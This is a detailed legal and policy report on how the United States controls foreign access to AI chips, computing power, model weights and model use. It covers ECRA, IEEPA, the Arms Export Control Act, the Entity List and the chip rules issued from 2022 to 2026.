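# Legal instruments for controlling international access to advanced AI: export controls, executive agreements, treaties and statute

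## What is being controlled, and which legal instruments can control it?

Governments control international access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by deciding which countries, companies and people abroad may obtain AI chips, computing power and models. Their four main legal instruments are export controls, executive agreements, treaties and statutes. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022. In June 2026 it applied export controls to AI models for the first time, when the Commerce Department ordered the developer Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the department lifted the controls on June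 30.

### Four things that cross a border

Chips are the most familiar case for the law because the specialised processors used to train and run large models are shipped as ordinary freight. Each sale has an identifiable seller, buyer and delivery address, so a government can require a licence beforehand and customs officers can inspect the shipment. Smugglers still get chips into banned countries, mainly because enforcers cannot track them effectively at scale, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review of the controls by the American Action Forum, a US think tank.

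A customer can use chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre over the internet. A Chinese company that may not buy a certain chip could therefore use the same chip in a third country. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, moved to restrict such arrangements. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The new licence requirement covers advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

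Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Weights cross a border as a file, and the sender keeps the original. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that export authorities see far less of these transfers than of freight, and that they may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Export controls generally exempt software already in the public domain. This matters because many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which no government can recall the copies.

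Model use is the most common form of access and the hardest to fit into export law. A user abroad sends a question to a server in the United States, which runs the model and returns only the answer. Because the user never holds the weights, the provider can cut off access at any moment, which the seller of a chip usually cannot do. Commerce had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic departed from this by treating access over a network as a controlled "release", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

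Renting chips and querying a model are both forms of remote access, in which the user receives neither the hardware nor the weights. To some extent, each kind of access can substitute for another. A company without chips can rent them, and a company that loses the use of one model can download the weights of a different one. Regulators have begun to write rules with this in mind, so a licence for hardware can also carry conditions on computing power and weights. BIS's January 2026 policy on licences for chip sales to China and Macau requires the final recipient of the chips to screen remote users. If that recipient rents out computing power, the policy also restricts the transfer of weights that customers train on the chips, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

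### Law for companies and law for states

Domestic law binds people and companies, so a chip maker that ships a product without a licence required by US regulation breaks the law. International agreements bind states. If two governments agree to keep advanced chips out of a third country, a chip seller in either country that made the agreement may keep selling there until its own government adopts a rule against it or applies one already in force.

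International law generally lets each state decide how to carry out its commitments at home, Stephen Mulligan of the Congressional Research Service explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023). He adds that American courts enforce some provisions of international agreements directly, which lawyers call self-executing, while other provisions have no effect in court until Congress passes a statute to implement them. The United States is still bound to its partners in the meantime, so if Congress never acts, the country may breach its international obligations without anyone breaking domestic law. SIPRI notes that states already use their own legislation to carry out non-proliferation treaties and the shared standards of export control groups.

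An agreement can still commit other governments to match a country's sales restrictions, which domestic law cannot do. When one country restricts sales alone, foreign competitors may take over the customers, a problem the American Action Forum finds in US controls that are stricter than those of Europe and Asia. Matching rules address that problem, provided the other governments keep their promise to impose them.

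### The four instruments

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item abroad, or sending any item for a listed use or to a listed user, without a government licence. The lists describe items by technical specifications, such as the speed of a chip. Rules based on use or user also cover unlisted items. For example, an ordinary computer program may need a licence if it is going to a missile project. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS can publish a rule for everyone, or impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter.

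An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the United States makes without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of the country's international agreements take this form. Congress authorises some of them by ordinary legislation, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on an earlier treaty. A third group, called sole executive agreements, rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the 1973 agreement that ended US participation in the Vietnam War. Governments also make political commitments, which include most joint declarations and memoranda. These have no legal force, though a government that breaks one may lose trust or influence.

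In international law, "treaty" means any binding written agreement between states, so other countries regard most executive agreements as treaties. In US law, it means only an agreement that the president has ratified after two thirds of the senators present approved it. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, which the president must accept in order to ratify. Below, "treaty" has the US meaning unless the context is international.

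A statute is a law that Congress enacts. Both houses must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most executive power over exports comes from statutes, and a new statute can widen that power, narrow it, or settle a question that BIS would otherwise decide. For example, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export control authority to remote and cloud-based access, according to the American Action Forum.

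### Why US law weighs most

Any state can write export controls, but few have much to withhold. Chips from US firms made up 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures from Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* reproduced by the American Action Forum. Nvidia accounted for 67 percent, Google for 18 and Amazon for 11. The United States also accounts for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and three of the five leading suppliers are American. The other two are ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The United States therefore has more leverage over chips than any other country. It also has strong leverage over equipment, but needs allies to use it effectively. How the US government divides this power among its branches matters to companies and governments in many other countries.

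### Congress, the president and delegation

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", and no clause gives the president a matching power. Presidents restrict trade mainly through powers that Congress delegates by statute to them or to an agency, usually on stated conditions. Congress did this as early as 1794, when it was about to leave for a five-month recess and authorised the president to lay an embargo on all ships in US ports if "the public safety shall so require". The grant lapsed with the recess. *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and Original Meaning* (2024) points out that it reached most of the economy, including trade between American ports.

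Some judges and scholars hold that Congress may not hand over too much of its lawmaking power, a principle known as the nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine poses little obvious threat to export controls. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that it does not apply to foreign commerce, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and Original Meaning* disputes that the founding generation recognised such an exception, because the embargo act also governed domestic shipping. On that reading, early Congresses delegated broadly in domestic matters too, which gives little support for striking down a delegation over exports.

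The current dispute is over how broadly to read the statutes. *Foreign Commerce Power*, a 2026 article in the *California Law Review*, argues that presidents have no independent constitutional power over foreign commerce and need authority delegated by Congress for every trade measure, including changes to export controls. The executive branch has argued that the president's constitutional role in foreign affairs calls for reading such delegations more broadly than ordinary economic ones.

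In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great economic and political weight must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress routinely intends to give presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs, an argument that Lawfare, a publication on national security law, traces to older Supreme Court opinions. Export controls have a firmer legal basis than tariffs in one respect, because IEEPA expressly includes the power to "prohibit" exportation but never mentions duties.

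For ranking a president's claims to power, lawyers usually turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. In a concurring opinion Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential powers "are not fixed but fluctuate", depending on what Congress has done, and sorted the possibilities into three categories:

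- The president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. Power is then "at its maximum", because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate. Courts start from a strong presumption that the act is valid.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on independent constitutional authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share that authority. Practical circumstances, and the silence of Congress itself, may decide the outcome.
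- The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

Truman's lawyers conceded that Congress had not authorised the seizure. Congress had not been silent either, because it had set out other procedures for taking over private property, and the president had used none of them. Jackson therefore placed the case in the last category.

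A licence requirement that fits the words of ECRA belongs at the top of Jackson's ranking. A sole executive agreement on a subject that Congress has left alone would fall in the "twilight zone". An agreement that Congress expressly opposes could be considered at the "lowest ebb", as Mulligan notes, but the Supreme Court has adopted Jackson's reasoning only in some cases and has not settled which framework it would apply to such an agreement. Jackson himself called the grouping "somewhat over-simplified". It can be applied only after someone has decided what Congress meant, which is often what disputes over new technology are about.

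### Five tests of executive discretion

Jackson's categories concern whether a president may act. They do not measure how much freedom the executive has in practice once the law allows it to act. That freedom, executive discretion, has several parts, and export controls, executive agreements, treaties and statutes can all be put to the same five tests:

- Consent: whose agreement does the executive need before it can act? For a treaty the answer is two thirds of the senators present; for a rule under an existing statute, Congress has already agreed.
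- Speed: how long does it take for a measure to bind anyone?
- Reasons: what must officials find or explain, and to whom?
- Review: can a court or Congress examine the decision, and can either undo it?
- Reversibility: how easily can the executive drop or change the measure on its own?

The IEEPA tariffs show how the tests work. President Donald Trump needed no new vote in Congress to impose them. In 2025 he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and to 125 percent the next day. Under the statute he had to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but the government maintained that no court could review the declaration. Trump could also lower rates or exempt products at will, and did so for coffee and beef. The courts did review the tariffs, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule until February 2026. Congress could have ended the underlying emergencies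 sooner, but only by enacting a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

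## What powers over exports has Congress already given the president?

Three statutes give the president most of the power to restrict exports of AI technology: the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Arms Export Control Act, which covers weapons and other items that the president places on a munitions list. The government has relied mainly on ECRA for AI.

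ECRA replaced the Export Administration Act of 1979, which was out of force for most of the two decades before 2018. During those lapses, presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring an emergency under IEEPA and renewing it every year, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). Congress largely wrote BIS's existing practice into the new statute. Unlike earlier export control laws, ECRA has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, so Congress no longer has a regular renewal vote at which it could demand changes.

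ECRA directs the president to control exports, shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country. It applies to both American and foreign sellers. Section 4812 of the U.S. Code also covers what US persons do anywhere in the world, but only in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, a few related projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Outside those subjects, ECRA controls items. A chip is plainly an item, but renting one out or answering a question with a model looks more like a service, so the statute fits remote access badly.

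The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section requires the president to rely on the Secretary of Commerce and other department heads to exercise these powers. BIS's detailed rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### How an export decision works

Suppose a US company wants to sell a server full of advanced AI chips to a data centre operator in Malaysia. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the facts that determine the seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The seller assesses these facts itself, and BIS usually learns of the deal beforehand only if the seller applies for a licence.

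**Do the EAR apply?** The EAR apply to items located in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products with American content or origins. They do not apply to items that another agency alone controls, or to most publicly available technology and software. The server is American, so the EAR apply to it and will still apply if the Malaysian buyer resells it to someone in a third country.

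An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. If a company there reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the EAR treat it as if the company had sent the material to the country that person comes from. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A chip designer may therefore need a licence before it shows certain blueprints to an engineer from China who works in its California office. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

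**Is the item on the control list?** The Commerce Control List identifies each type of item by a five-character code. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which "3" stands for electronics and "A" for equipment. Sellers may choose the code themselves or ask BIS, which must answer, but a seller that gets the code wrong is still liable for exporting without a licence. Items that no entry describes are classed as EAR99, and most of these can be exported to most countries without a licence.

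BIS can also put a new technology on the list temporarily while agencies decide how to treat it. BIS created this temporary category in 2012 for items that give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that it wants to control for any foreign policy reason. In January 2020 it applied the category to software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images.

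**Where is it going?** Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The Country Chart has a row for each country and a column for each reason, and an "X" where they meet means the seller needs a licence. BIS names the destinations directly for some entries. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so the seller in this example needs a licence unless the Malaysian operator has an American parent.

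The seller must check who will use the item and for what, even if it is classified EAR99. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) listed separate restrictions for chemical and biological weapons, naval nuclear propulsion and several other uses, and BIS has since added rules for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking. Because of the November 2026 rule on remote access, the seller must also find out whether the data centre will serve companies based in China. It cannot protect itself by declining to ask, because the EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable.

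BIS has written standing exceptions for some transactions that would otherwise need a licence, such as some temporary exports and replacement parts. These exceptions are mostly unavailable when a licence is required because of the user, the use or an embargo.

**How will BIS judge the application?** If the seller needs a licence and no exception applies, the outcome depends on a review policy that BIS has set in advance:

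- Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows why its case is different. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) set this policy for a group of Russian entities.
- Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular buyer, item and use without a starting presumption.
- Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a specific reason not to.

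The review policy often matters more than the licence requirement, because BIS can close a market to a product, or reopen it, by changing the presumption without changing the control list. Congress has fixed the result in only a few situations. Section 4813 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to refuse a licence for an activity that would make a "material contribution" to a nuclear explosive device, a missile or a chemical or biological weapon. Commerce must also refuse exports that would significantly harm the US defence industrial base, for instance by reducing the supply of something the military is likely to buy.

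Commerce decides licence applications together with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and can go from there to the president. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and can later suspend or revoke it.

### The Entity List

The Entity List is the main tool for restricting a particular foreign company. BIS first published it in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, according to BIS's *Entity List* page. BIS later widened the grounds to cover any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry states which items need a licence and what review policy applies. Many entries cover everything subject to the EAR, so selling a listed company even an ordinary American laptop may require a licence.

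A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the list. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities* requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has engaged in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. That standard requires some evidence, but not much. The company need not have broken any law, and the risk may come from something outside its control, such as a host government that blocks American inspectors. The committee adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A listed company can ask for removal in writing, and BIS treats its reply as a final decision. BIS may not use this rule to list a US person.

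Because entries name particular companies, a listed company can sometimes buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed entities own at least 50 percent. That November, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

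### "Is informed" letters

Section 4813 also allows BIS to tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence. This is the statutory basis for "is informed" letters. A letter can cover an item that is not on the control list, and BIS does not have to publish anything.

Under the EAR, BIS may send a letter about a particular buyer if it sees an unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front for a listed entity, or if it has the same kind of specific facts that would justify a place on the Entity List. Only two named senior officials, or people acting at their direction, may give notice on the second ground. They may do so orally if written notice follows within two working days. Other parts of the EAR allow similar notices for other risks, including use by foreign military intelligence.

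According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific customers in China, and public rules have often followed. The letters let BIS stop a shipment while it drafts a general rule. But only the recipients learn what the government now considers dangerous, and competitors that have received no letter can keep selling.

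The letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 used the same tool against all foreign nationals instead of specific customers, and Just Security calls that breadth unprecedented. S&P Global reports that Anthropic turned off both models for everyone because it could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones.

### Penalties

A company that ignores a letter because it doubts the letter's legality takes a serious risk. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets a fine of up to $1 million for wilfully violating ECRA, the EAR or an order under them, and individuals can also face up to 20 years in prison. Courts also order convicted offenders to forfeit the proceeds.

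Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. Commerce can impose a fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the government raises the dollar figure with inflation each year, as the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* page notes. The second formula matters more for AI hardware, since an unlawful sale of $100 million of servers could bring a civil fine of $200 million. Commerce can also bar the company from exporting anything the EAR cover, which could be worse than the fine for a chip maker with mostly foreign customers. Commerce must first offer the company a formal hearing, one of the few points at which ECRA gives a company full procedural rights.

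### The limits in ECRA's own text

In section 4811, Congress stated a policy for using these powers. Under that policy, the United States will use export controls only after "full consideration" of their effect on the economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy. The section also calls for transparent and predictable controls, warns that controls by one country alone generally work less well on items widely available elsewhere, and says that officials must keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership.

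The last paragraph appears to be the strictest, because it allows the executive to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. Read literally, this would prohibit a control that protects national security but damages American leadership in AI. In practice, the requirement is hard to apply because the objectives conflict. Predictability and flexibility to meet new threats, for example, are objectives in the same paragraph. ECRA does not require officials to find in writing that a control serves every objective, and it exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually use to challenge agency action in court.

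The phrase "foreign policy" loosens the limits further, because a president who cannot show that a chip would strengthen a foreign army can still say that restricting it advances US diplomacy. Akin Gump points out that since 1949, export control statutes have allowed controls only for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply, which should rule out controls that solely protect American companies from competition. But an administration can usually get around this limit by describing an economic aim as a security one.

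ECRA's firm limits require or forbid specific acts, so an outsider can tell whether officials complied. Commerce may not charge a fee for handling a licence application, and it must tell an applicant why it refused. It must also give three congressional committees 30 days' notice before it licenses certain exports with military potential to a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. The notice must describe the items and give the reasons for the sale. The statute's target of deciding applications within 30 days is not binding, because it is only a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion.

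### Emerging and foundational technologies

Congress wrote Section 4817 of ECRA for technologies the control list does not yet cover. The section grew out of a dispute over a 2018 bill. An early version would have let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, also review overseas joint ventures by American technology companies. Critics replied that this would catch many harmless investments but miss sales of the same technology. Congress instead told the export control agencies to look for important new technologies and control them however they changed hands.

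The text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the president to run a continuing process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The process must include a period for public notice and comment. Commerce then sets "appropriate controls" on these technologies. With some exceptions, it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo. The State Department must also propose that other countries adopt the control. If the relevant group of countries has not done so after three years, the responsible agency decides whether security concerns justify the United States keeping the control alone.

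Much of this is firmer than section 4811, but it leaves two ways to move faster. Commerce may use "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. The second way is broader, because the section is not exclusive. Akin Gump observes that the government would have the same authority over these technologies without the section, so an administration that finds the process slow can control the technology under its general powers.

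The Anthropic letter cited the provision on controls in section 4817 as one of its two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. Six days later, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of the House asked Commerce whether it had completed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority.

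The text gives some support to both sides. Interim controls would be of little use if Commerce always had to wait for public comments, which favours reading the provision as an emergency power. But it applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the comment period is part of that identification. On this reading, which follows the words more closely, Commerce may control a technology quickly, but only after the agencies have identified it. Even if critics are right, the practical effect could be small, because Commerce could send a similar letter under section 4813 alone if it had grounds there.

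### IEEPA and the exemption for information

IEEPA can cover transactions that ECRA does not cover well. Once the president has declared an emergency, the government can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. That includes payments, contracts, investments and services. The president could use it to bar American companies from renting computing power or selling model subscriptions to particular foreign customers, without arguing that a service is an export. In January 2021 President Trump invoked IEEPA to order Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers.

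To use this power, the president must formally declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. That requirement fits a foreign military's use of AI better than a dangerous flaw in an American model. The president must also publish the declaration, report to Congress and renew the emergency each year. These requirements have not been much of an obstacle, and presidents have kept dozens of such emergencies in force at the same time.

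The exemptions constrain the president more. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". A 1994 amendment extended this to any format or means of transmission. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked parts of the Trump administration's ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, in part because users exchange such materials on it.

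Whether model weights are informational materials is an open question. Weights are information in the ordinary sense, and Congress said that the exemption applies regardless of format. But people use weights to perform tasks and rarely read them, so a court might see them as closer to a machine than to a book. A model's output raises a separate problem, because long-standing Treasury sanctions rules exclude from the exemption any material that was not fully created when the transaction took place, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it.

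Switching to ECRA might not avoid the problem. Section 4813 forbids using ECRA to restrict any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect, except donated goods such as food and medicine. Section 4817 repeats the prohibition for emerging technologies. The Berman Amendment does not protect materials that were subject to certain controls under the Export Administration Act of 1979, but Congress repealed those provisions when it passed ECRA, so what this exclusion now covers is open to argument. A ruling that model weights are informational materials could therefore weaken the government's position under both IEEPA and ECRA.

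### The Arms Export Control Act

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles and defense services" and control their export. The State Department maintains the resulting US Munitions List and licenses exports under its own regulations. ECRA expressly leaves this authority intact, so the president could move an AI system from the Commerce Department's control list to the Munitions List without new legislation. The Munitions List may already cover a model built to select targets for a weapon.

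The Arms Export Control Act would reach further than ECRA in two ways. It covers services, including help that an American gives a foreign person in using or developing a defence article, so remote assistance can need a licence even if no files or hardware are transferred. It also requires American manufacturers of defence articles to register with the State Department whether or not they export, which would give the government a starting point for overseeing domestic AI development.

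Putting general-purpose AI on the munitions list would come close to banning ordinary international sales of a model with millions of foreign users. Munitions exports need a licence for almost every country, including most allies, and the State Department normally refuses licences for China. Foreign products that contain a controlled American component stay under US control, however small the component. Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list in 1999. American manufacturers blamed the change for lost business, and in 2013 Congress allowed the president to move most satellites back. Adding an item is also easier than removing one, since the president must give Congress 30 days' notice before taking anything off the list. Congress also reviews large munitions sales.

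### Investment abroad, and what no export law reaches

A company can also pass on technology and expertise by investing in a foreign competitor. Treasury rules in force since January 2025 prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and require investors to report others. The rules rely on a national emergency that President Joe Biden declared under IEEPA. In December 2025 Congress passed a separate statute on outbound investment controls, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, and directed Treasury to write regulations under it.

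None of these laws sets up a general licensing system for building AI inside the United States. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed the federal powers that might contribute to such a system. They ranked the EAR and IEEPA among the most promising, but concluded that a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation.

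### How much discretion ECRA leaves

The president can use ECRA without the consent of anyone outside the executive branch. The statute requires Commerce to consult State, Defense and Energy on the control lists, but the White House can decide who actually writes the rules. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 rule on remote access, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ECRA names neither among the agencies that Commerce must consult on the lists.

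How quickly a control takes effect depends on its form. A letter can bind a company almost at once, as the letter to Anthropic did. A general rule takes longer to draft, but BIS does not have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. The president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR, but the statute sets no minimum notice period and gives the committees no vote.

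Officials owe different explanations to different people. The two committees receive the "intent and rationale" of an amendment, and an applicant learns why Commerce refused a licence, but the public may learn nothing about an "is informed" letter. S&P Global reports that when members of Congress pressed Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in July 2026 on whether the bureau had done its own analysis of Anthropic's models, he replied that another part of the Commerce Department handled this.

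Review of export controls is mostly political. According to the U.S. Code and FindLaw, Commerce must send Congress an annual report on how its controls affect security, technological leadership and licence processing times, and another every 180 days on its work under section 4817. Submitting these reports does not suspend any control. Because of ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, most decisions cannot be challenged in court by the usual route, though some constitutional and statutory challenges remain possible.

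The president can lift most export controls as easily as impose them. Commerce lifted the Anthropic controls after 18 days, following what Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, describes as a review of national security concerns. It suspended the Affiliates Rule about six weeks after publishing it, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension of the suspension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. This flexibility is useful in negotiations because foreign governments can ask for relief as part of a deal. Congress has made controls difficult to lift mainly for state sponsors of terrorism. To take a country off that list, the president must first certify to Congress that its government has changed fundamentally and renounced terrorism, or that it has supported no terrorism for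 six months and promises not to in future.

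## How have those powers been used on AI chips since 2022?

Since 2022 BIS has used ECRA to change the rules on AI chips several times without needing a vote in Congress. Under the Biden administration, it cut China off from the best AI chips and designed a licensing system for almost the whole world. Under the Trump administration, it dropped the worldwide system in May 2025 and began to reopen part of the Chinese market that summer.

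### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In August 2022 BIS sent "is informed" letters that stopped the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD from selling their fastest AI chips to China without a licence. A public rule followed on October 7. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip reached both a processing score of 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The rule covered AI chips made in Taiwan because the factories there rely on American technology. It also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment.

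Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its restricted A100 chip but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. It then made the H800, a similarly limited version of the newer H100. Nvidia could legally sell both the A800 and the H800 in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. It also began to measure performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling several small, fast chips in place of a large one. BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, mostly because buyers there might pass chips on to China. The requirement also applied to Chinese companies abroad, such as the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company.

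### Calculating total processing performance

The 2023 rule named the processing score total processing performance (TPP). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The formula doubles the result because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Advertised speeds already include this doubling, so a chip's TPP equals its advertised speed multiplied by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

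BIS counts only a chip's "dense" speed, with every number processed, but manufacturers often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so its dense speed is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

Under the 2023 thresholds, a data centre chip needs a licence for China if it has any of the following:

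- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The H200's TPP is more than three times the first threshold. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 has a dense 8-bit speed of 296 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 points below the second threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, also below the third threshold. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025.

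### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, and it also controlled the weights of some advanced models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries largely without limits.
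- About 150 other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, could receive chips up to a cap.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau, remained under a presumption of denial.

The cap for a country in the middle tier was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. This was roughly 50,000 H100 or H200 chips, which have about the same TPP. Small orders did not count towards the cap if the buyer stayed below 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate and larger allowances. A large American cloud provider with this status could put up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, but it had to keep at least half in the United States.

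The rule was a broad use of ECRA, which tells officials to restrict exports "only to the extent necessary". BIS argued that caps would make diversion to China harder and keep the most advanced AI development in the United States and allied countries. Nvidia and other critics replied that the rule would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Both arguments have a basis in ECRA's statement of policy.

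No court had to choose between them. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department also said it would write a replacement. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that he did not want one because the rule was not "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

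### How the H20 lost its market and regained it

The H20 calculated slowly but read data from its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100. Running a finished model for users often depends more on memory speed than on calculation speed, so the H20 was more useful than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

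In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Donald Trump announced the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue. BIS closed and reopened a market worth billions of dollars in about four months without changing its published thresholds.

By then Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

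### The January 2026 rule

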